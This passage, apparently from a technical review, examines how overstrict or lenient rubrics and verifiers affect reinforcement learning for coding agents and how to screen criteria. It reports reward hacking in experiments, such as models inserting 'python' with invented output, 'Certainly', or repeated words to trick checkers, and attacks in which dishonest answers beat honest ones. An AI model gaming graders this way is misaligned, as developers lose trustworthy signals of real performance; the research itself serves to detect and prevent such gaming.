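| 10 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Even a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs produced a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for an accurate one. Rad and colleagues predict from a mathematical model that, as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not the level it finally reaches. They stopped every run after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the slower runs would have caught up.

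They also conclude that false acceptances are more harmful than false rejections, since a 70% false acceptance rate hurt training more than a 70% false rejection rate. Their formula suggests that this depends on how often the agent succeeds. In it, the push towards correct attempts is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When an agent solves 13% of problems and the verifier rejects 70% of its successes, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small (about 0.19), so each reward has a large effect. With 70% false acceptances, most attempts earn a reward and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The push is equal in the two settings when the agent solves half of its tasks, and above that point false rejections slow the agent's learning more. Many coding agents already solve more than half of SWE-bench Verified, so the experiment may understate how much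 random false rejections would slow their training.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit a whole group of attempts or single attempts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed 10% of the test verdicts in four ways. The researchers then used accurate tests to score the trained models on 90 other problems.

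| What the researchers reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All verdicts for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's verdicts for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All verdicts for a single attempt | 0.863 |
| Single verdicts | 0.852 |

Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its opposite. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is still 80% of the correct one. If a verifier rejects every attempt in a group, all rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that group. An error in judging a single attempt can rank a wrong program above a correct one without changing the order of the other attempts. Most of these settings had only two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

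Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a correct program that was rejected once would usually pass the next time. An overstrict criterion lowers the score of the same solution every time, and the researchers say their experiments don't cover such persistent errors.

Naturally occurring false rejections moderately reduced performance in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report a study of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, often because of their notation or format. Of these, 38.5% were correct. Having a small model recheck the rejected answers during training raised the final average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

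### Errors an agent can learn to avoid

An overstrict criterion causes systematic errors, because the lost marks depend on a feature of the patch, such as which file it changes. Since that feature always loses marks, the agent can learn to avoid it, which it couldn't do if the errors were random.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on its verdicts. One version of the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and reached about the same accuracy as with the perfect checker, but took longer to do so.

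A more extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

These results are reassuring about accuracy, but the accuracy score doesn't record that a user who asked in English now gets an answer in Chinese. Similarly, if a rubric taught a coding agent an unnecessary habit, the agent could still solve the same share of tasks, and a benchmark based on tests would miss the change.

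The agent is probably more likely to acquire such a habit if the same demand recurs often. If many rubrics require a new test for every bug fix, the agent could learn to write one each time. A requirement to change `figure.py` applies to one Matplotlib task and teaches the agent little about where to edit other projects. At most, the agent might learn to prefer the most conventional place. Over thousands of tasks, criteria about particular files might therefore act more like random errors and mainly slow learning, while demands that recur across tasks might shape the agent's habits, though no one has tested this distinction.

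Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject can't teach the model anything. A rubric with partial marks could do worse, because wrong attempts might still earn different scores and mislead the agent.

An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi suggests that model-written verifiers are prone to false rejections. In the audit, repair tests that a language model had written for coding environments were defective and rejected the reference patch 61.9% of the time.

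### The opposite danger

Systematic false acceptances do more damage in the arithmetic experiments, because the model can learn to trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

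Using the perfect checker at every tenth training step mostly prevented a stall like this. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded.

Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with real rubrics in medicine and science. Before training, their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly failed 6.8% on medical answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Training then increased the errors that benefited the model. In science, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 63% to 75%. On the separate HealthBench test, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

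The judge gave most of the wrong credits because it read the criteria loosely. In 36.0% of cases, it gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in much the same proportions.

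Training with a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this imbalance and the model's longer answers as a correlation, and they trained each setup only once.

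A rubric can also be too easy for the best answers, giving them all the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors at the top of the range matter most. In their mathematical model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because this grows exponentially with the reward, mistakes among high-scoring answers have the largest effect. In their calculations, a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the ideal result at moderate drift.

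They tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on general and medical prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then repeatedly compared the two highest-scoring answers from a varied pool and added or revised criteria to tell them apart. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts (%) | Medical prompts (%) |
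|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3 | 21.7 |
| Refined on four pairs of varied, strong answers | 39.7 | 34.4 |

In longer medical runs, models trained on the first rubrics began to decline after about 60 steps, and those trained on the refined rubrics after about 160. The refined rubrics still ranked only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers correctly, up from 40.3% with the first rubrics, though this measure counts every tie as an error.

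For coding agents, the same remedy could make rubrics too strict. It looks for new distinctions among top-scoring patches, where most correct patches fall. If two strong patches differ only in where they fix the bug, a model that has to tell them apart may make the location a criterion.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for rubrics that rank a dishonest answer at least as high as an honest one. Its 169 main tasks ask for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the gap. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score highly, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it against the rubric, and Opus 5 checked whether the answer made unsupported claims. This attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between.

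One task asks for a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence gives no such probability and includes no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave the answer "0.0%" 100 out of 100, on the grounds that there were no trials, and gave the honest answer 36. The rubric was too strict in penalizing admitted uncertainty and too lenient in rewarding an invented number.

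Qin and colleagues do not count a harsh rubric as exploited if it still ranks the honest answer first, which is similar to CER's condition for selection. Their rates depend heavily on how the final check is done. On one set of 45 difficult tasks, changing only this produced rates from 33.3% to 75.6%. The study shows that exploitable rubrics exist, but it does not show how quickly a coding agent would learn to exploit them, because no model was trained on the rubrics and the tasks do not involve coding.

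*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models with a judge that was deliberately given a bias they can exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, models exploited six of the eight biases tested, after 68 to 478 training steps. Models took longer to find biases that were less closely tied to the task.

### Over-engineered code and fewer kinds of solution

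No published experiment has isolated the effect of overstrict criteria on reinforcement learning for coding agents. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of verifiers for such agents but no study of how those verifiers' errors affect training. Egashira and colleagues leave both code and rubric rewards to future work. The coding experiments by Rad and colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues used short programs and random errors. The *SWE-TRACE* experiment compares using a whole rubric with using none, and the two SWE-RM classifiers differed in overall accuracy, so neither comparison shows the effect of strictness alone.

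The claim that overstrict rubrics produce over-engineered code is therefore a hypothesis, though it has a plausible mechanism. If all eight patches in a group work and a criterion requires an extra test or more error handling, GRPO reinforces the patches that include it, and the agent may start adding it everywhere. The longer answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments fit this account, but the agents in *SWE-TRACE* became more economical under a rubric that penalises wasted steps. Cognition blames needlessly long code on training with tests alone, so finding such code in an agent trained on rubrics wouldn't show that the rubrics caused it.

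Overstrict criteria might also reduce the variety of an agent's solutions. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts some loss of variety even with a perfect verifier. The agent samples its most common correct approach more often, so that approach gets more reinforcement and eventually crowds out the others. An overstrict criterion could speed up this loss or cause a different approach to dominate. A developer who generates many attempts and picks the best would then have fewer distinct repairs to choose from, which matters most when the usual approach doesn't work. To attribute the loss to the rubric, a researcher would have to show that the agent lost more variety than it would have with accurate tests alone.

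## Can overstrict criteria be found and removed before training?

Test-based benchmarks can miss the habits that an overstrict criterion teaches, so developers have good reason to look for such criteria before training. Fitting a rubric's weights to past test results removes some overstrict criteria, but only where the tests are correct. The table compares six other remedies, some of which researchers have tried only outside coding.

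| Remedy | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the reference patch | One accepted fix per task | Demands that the accepted fix doesn't meet | Demands that merely describe that fix |
| Grade several different correct patches | Alternatives known to be correct | Demands that rule out one of those alternatives | Approaches that nobody has written |
| Adapt the tests to each patch | Tests, a working environment and a capable model | Rejections over names and wording | Rejections over behaviour that the task leaves open |
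| Let the judge ignore the rubric | A judge trained to recognise bad rubrics | Rubrics that point to the wrong answer | One bad criterion in a good rubric |
| Attack the rubric and repair it | Models that write and confirm flawed answers | Missing or vague criteria | Overstrict criteria, including any that the repair adds |
| Add generated tests | A working environment | Low rubric scores for patches that work | Demands that the rubric and the tests share |

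### Grading code that is known to be correct

The cheapest check is to grade the reference patch against the rubric and look at each criterion the patch fails. Grading it costs a fraction of a cent once the rubric exists. In the Matplotlib rubric, this check would flag all four criteria about filling in the locator's link.

Someone still has to read each flagged criterion and decide whether to keep, reword or delete it, since the judge or the human fix may be at fault instead. They could also make the criterion a bonus, as *sudo L7* does with 90 of its 1,287 criteria. This helps less in training, because under GRPO a bonus for some attempts lowers the advantage of the rest.

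Deleting criteria can also let bad patches through. For example, deleting only the four criteria about the link would let the empty-box patch pass. A developer therefore also needs some known bad patches to check that the shortened rubric still rejects them.

Grading the reference patch with the rubric can't reveal an overstrict criterion that merely describes that patch. If the Matplotlib rubric had required a call to `fig._get_renderer()`, Matplotlib's own code would have met the criterion, but a correct patch that got the renderer another way would have lost marks.

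Several different correct patches make a better check. Suppose a fraction f of all correct patches fail a criterion. If a developer grades n correct patches drawn independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes the criterion is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If f is 0.2, one patch exposes the criterion 20% of the time, five patches 67% and ten patches 89%. These figures assume that the patches are independent, but patches by the same agent are not. If all ten repair the bug in the same way, they are only slightly more likely to expose the criterion than a single patch.

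Past attempts that passed the tests are a convenient source of alternative solutions, though some wrong patches also pass when the tests are weak. Hard tasks may have no passing attempts.

### Attempts from different models

An experiment with spreadsheets suggests that the variety of attempts used to repair a rubric matters. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had a model grade attempts against a rubric and cite evidence for each verdict. Other models then looked for criteria that an attempt had failed despite doing what the user wanted, and reworded those criteria. The researchers compared repairs based on one attempt with repairs based on attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

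Each method changed about 30 of 259 rubrics, but only nine rubrics were changed by both. The three models' attempts led to changes in 20 rubrics that the single attempt had not changed. Reviewing agents examined 19 of these and judged that 11 had improved, four were about as good as before and four had become worse. They also found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so checking against the reference alone would have favoured the wrong answer in those cases.

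Some of the bad repairs occurred because all three models had made the same mistake and the new rubric accepted it. A high failure rate on a criterion is a good reason to reread it, but not to relax it automatically. Hasanbeig and colleagues also warn against deleting a criterion just because every attempt meets it. A rule against damaging existing data may be essential even if no attempt in the sample breaks it.

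### How FrontierCode tests its rubrics

FrontierCode relies on people to write varied solutions for testing its rubrics. According to Lu and colleagues, each task's author first checks every criterion by hand and records the reason for it. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Cognition's agent Devin looks for further ways to cheat.

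Next, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. This tests the weights as well as the criteria. For example, if a solution with one small flaw scores far below its intended score, the author may have given a matter of style too much weight or made it a blocker. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers also solve a random sample of tasks themselves to see whether the grading is fair.

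The author decides what counts as a valid alternative, so the procedure can find criteria that are stricter than the author intended, but it misses cases where the author's intention is itself stricter than the request. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, the author regards writing the later lines directly to standard error as a fault, and so would never use a patch that does this as the valid alternative.

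FrontierCode also reduces the strictness of ordinary tests. For some complex tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the application code, to fit the names and wording in the agent's patch. The adapted tests then run as usual. In the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, such a tool could replace the undisclosed name `get_annotation` with the name the agent chose, so that the tests check whether the function works.

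This remedy suits cases where only the labels differ. It wouldn't help in the scikit-learn task, where making `copy` work and printing a deprecation warning are different behaviours. The adapting model can also make mistakes. If it edits the application code, it might repair a fault that the tests should have caught.

Another FrontierCode check runs the agent's new tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. A check like this lets a rubric require a meaningful test without specifying which file it goes in or what it contains.

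Cognition describes its reported 81% improvement over other benchmarks in two ways. The introduction to Lu and colleagues' article gives a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That would cover only wrong patches that pass, so it would not be evidence about overstrict grading. Later, the article gives 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, based on an analysis of agents' attempts. Misclassification here includes correct patches that fail, but most of the improvement could still come from accepting fewer wrong patches.

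The baseline is also weak, given the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. And the comparison covers FrontierCode as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the alternative solutions contributed.

### Letting the judge ignore a bad rubric

A developer could also leave bad rubrics in place and train the judge to recognise them. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, do this for judges that choose the better of two answers. They start with pairs for which the better answer is known, and have a model write 16 rubrics for each pair. For each rubric r, they measure how strongly the judge favours the better answer:

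$$m(r) = \log p(\text{better} \mid r) - \log p(\text{worse} \mid r)$$

Let m₀ be the same quantity without a rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if m(r) is above both 0 and m₀, and as misleading if m(r) is below both. The researchers train the rubric writer to prefer the most helpful rubric over the most misleading one. They train the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. In use, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and decides without one.

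The method raised the average accuracy of a judge based on Qwen3-8B to 78.5% on four general benchmarks. The same model trained without rubrics reached 74.7%, or 75.6% with rubrics it had written itself. A judge based on the weaker Tulu3-8B improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, while untrained rubrics lowered its accuracy to 52.8%.

Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the share of bad rubrics, using 300 pairs for which GPT-5 had rated at least one rubric as good and another as bad. When the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, accuracy dropped from 73% to 52% for an ordinary Qwen judge, but only from 76% to 70% for the C2 judge. With Tulu and mostly good rubrics, the C2 judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one (51% versus 53%), possibly because it rejected some useful rubrics.

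The tests included some coding questions but no agents repairing repositories, and two features of the method would limit its use there. The judge accepts or rejects a whole rubric, so it can't remove one overstrict criterion without discarding the sound ones too. Whether it labels a rubric helpful or misleading also depends on which answers it is comparing. The invented SymPy rubric would probably count as misleading for Patches A and B, where it favours the wrong one, but helpful for A and C. In GRPO training, the judge would need to decide once for the whole group whether to use the rubric, since scores given with and without it aren't comparable.

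### Does closing loopholes cause false rejections?

Many efforts to improve rubrics look for the opposite fault, giving full marks to a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. An attacker model writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion, and a quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewing model approves. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

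On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the request and 74.0% for the best rival method, from *Chasing the Tail*. On the two sets about code, the repairs raised accuracy from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 chat prompts with GRPO. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, but none of this training involved coding agents.

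The paper doesn't measure false rejections. Its accuracy figure shows how often the better answer scores higher, but an answer can rank first and still lose marks unfairly. The instructions tell the rubric writer not to exclude alternative correct answers, but no step checks this by grading a known correct answer. A developer could add that check and accept a repair to the rubric only if every known correct answer scores at least as high as before.

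In one of the paper's experiments, average accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing an answer that contained them. On one set of chat questions, it fell to 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed flaws can penalise valid answers.

The benchmark by Qin and colleagues can be used to measure this outside coding. Besides its unanswerable tasks, it has 48 answerable ones, 36 of which look like traps. Each comes with a correct answer, an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer. If a repaired rubric scores the refusal above the correct answer, the repair has made it too strict.

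The best coding evidence concerns tests rather than rubrics. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified that would catch wrong patches, then to loosen any that depended on details of the reference patch. GPT-5 also wrote variants of the reference patch that were meant to be subtly faulty. A vote of three models judged some of these harmless, and GPT-5 relaxed any test that a harmless variant failed.

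Despite these safeguards, the researchers found tests that still enforced details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%), and revised or removed them by hand. The harmless variants may have been too similar to the reference patch to expose these tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the 10.6%, which Yu and colleagues call a false-negative rate, is the share of tasks with a problematic new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

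After the corrections, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Two researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The stronger tests caught many real faults, but they also created new false rejections that the automatic safeguards missed.

It is sometimes unclear whether a new demand is fair. One Django task involves passing a database password to another program as an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text with `str()`, and a new test checks this with a password that isn't text. Yu and colleagues count 25 patches without the conversion as wrong. That is right if Django allows non-text passwords, but if it doesn't, the test enforces a precaution that the task didn't require.

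### Adding generated tests

Combining the rubric with independent evidence can also limit the effect of an overstrict criterion. The hybrid verifier from Raghavendra and colleagues aggregates scores from rubrics and generated tests, and it outperformed both methods.

Suppose a model writes ten tests for the SymPy task, and the correct Patch A passes all ten while the wrong Patch B passes six. Patch A's rubric score was 0.7 and Patch B's was 0.8. Averaging each patch's rubric score with the share of tests it passed gives 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B, so the correct patch now ranks first.

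Combining rubrics with tests doesn't remove the overstrict criterion. If every attempt passes all the tests, the rubric still determines the ranking. The rubrics and tests may also share mistakes, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both from the same bug reports. For 16 attempts, the combination would cost about 81 cents per task, nearly three times as much as rubrics alone, and it needs a working environment. Developers can use the tests more sparingly to find suspect criteria, by reviewing any criterion that patches often fail even when they pass every generated test.

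### Screening three criteria for one bug

The Matplotlib bug, in which saving a figure crashed because the locator had no renderer, shows how a screening could work. Three criteria from the rubric, in shortened form, are:

1. The inset keeps its correct position and size.
2. The patch edits the locator's `__call__` method to fill in its link to the figure.
3. The patch fills in the link before the locator measures the inset.

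The screening uses three correct patches and one bad one. The first correct patch is Matplotlib's own code. The other two are invented, and the example assumes they work. One fills in the link and uses it to get a renderer, and the other changes the saving code to pass a renderer to the locator. The bad patch is the one that returns an empty box.

| Criterion | Matplotlib's own code | Fills in the link | Changes the saving code | Empty box (bad) |
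|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Position and size | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 2. Edits `__call__` | Fails | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 3. Fills in the link first | Fails | Meets | Fails | Fails |

Criterion 1 is sound because every correct patch meets it, the bad patch fails it, and a user who saves a chart would expect it. Criterion 2 is over-specified because two correct patches fail it. It would have looked fine if the only patch available had been the one that fills in the link.

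Criterion 3 gives the same verdicts as criterion 2, and both are worded to penalise a patch for not filling in the link, so the developer can delete criterion 3. Matching verdicts alone wouldn't show that it is redundant, since two different requirements can happen to pass and fail the same patches.

To rewrite criterion 2, the developer has to ask what the edit was meant to achieve. A first attempt might be "the locator works when Matplotlib calls it without a renderer". This accepts Matplotlib's own code but rejects the patch that changes the saving code so that the locator always receives a renderer. A better version is "saving a figure that contains an inset with a tight crop finishes without an error", which describes what the user needs. All three correct patches meet it, as does the empty-box patch, which still fails criterion 1.

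With equal weights, Matplotlib's own code and the patch to the saving code each score 0.33 on the original three criteria, while the patch that fills in the link scores 1. After the screening, all three correct patches score 1 and the empty-box patch scores 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold. The new wording is harder to check from the changed lines alone, but running the save would show whether a patch meets it wherever the project has a working environment.
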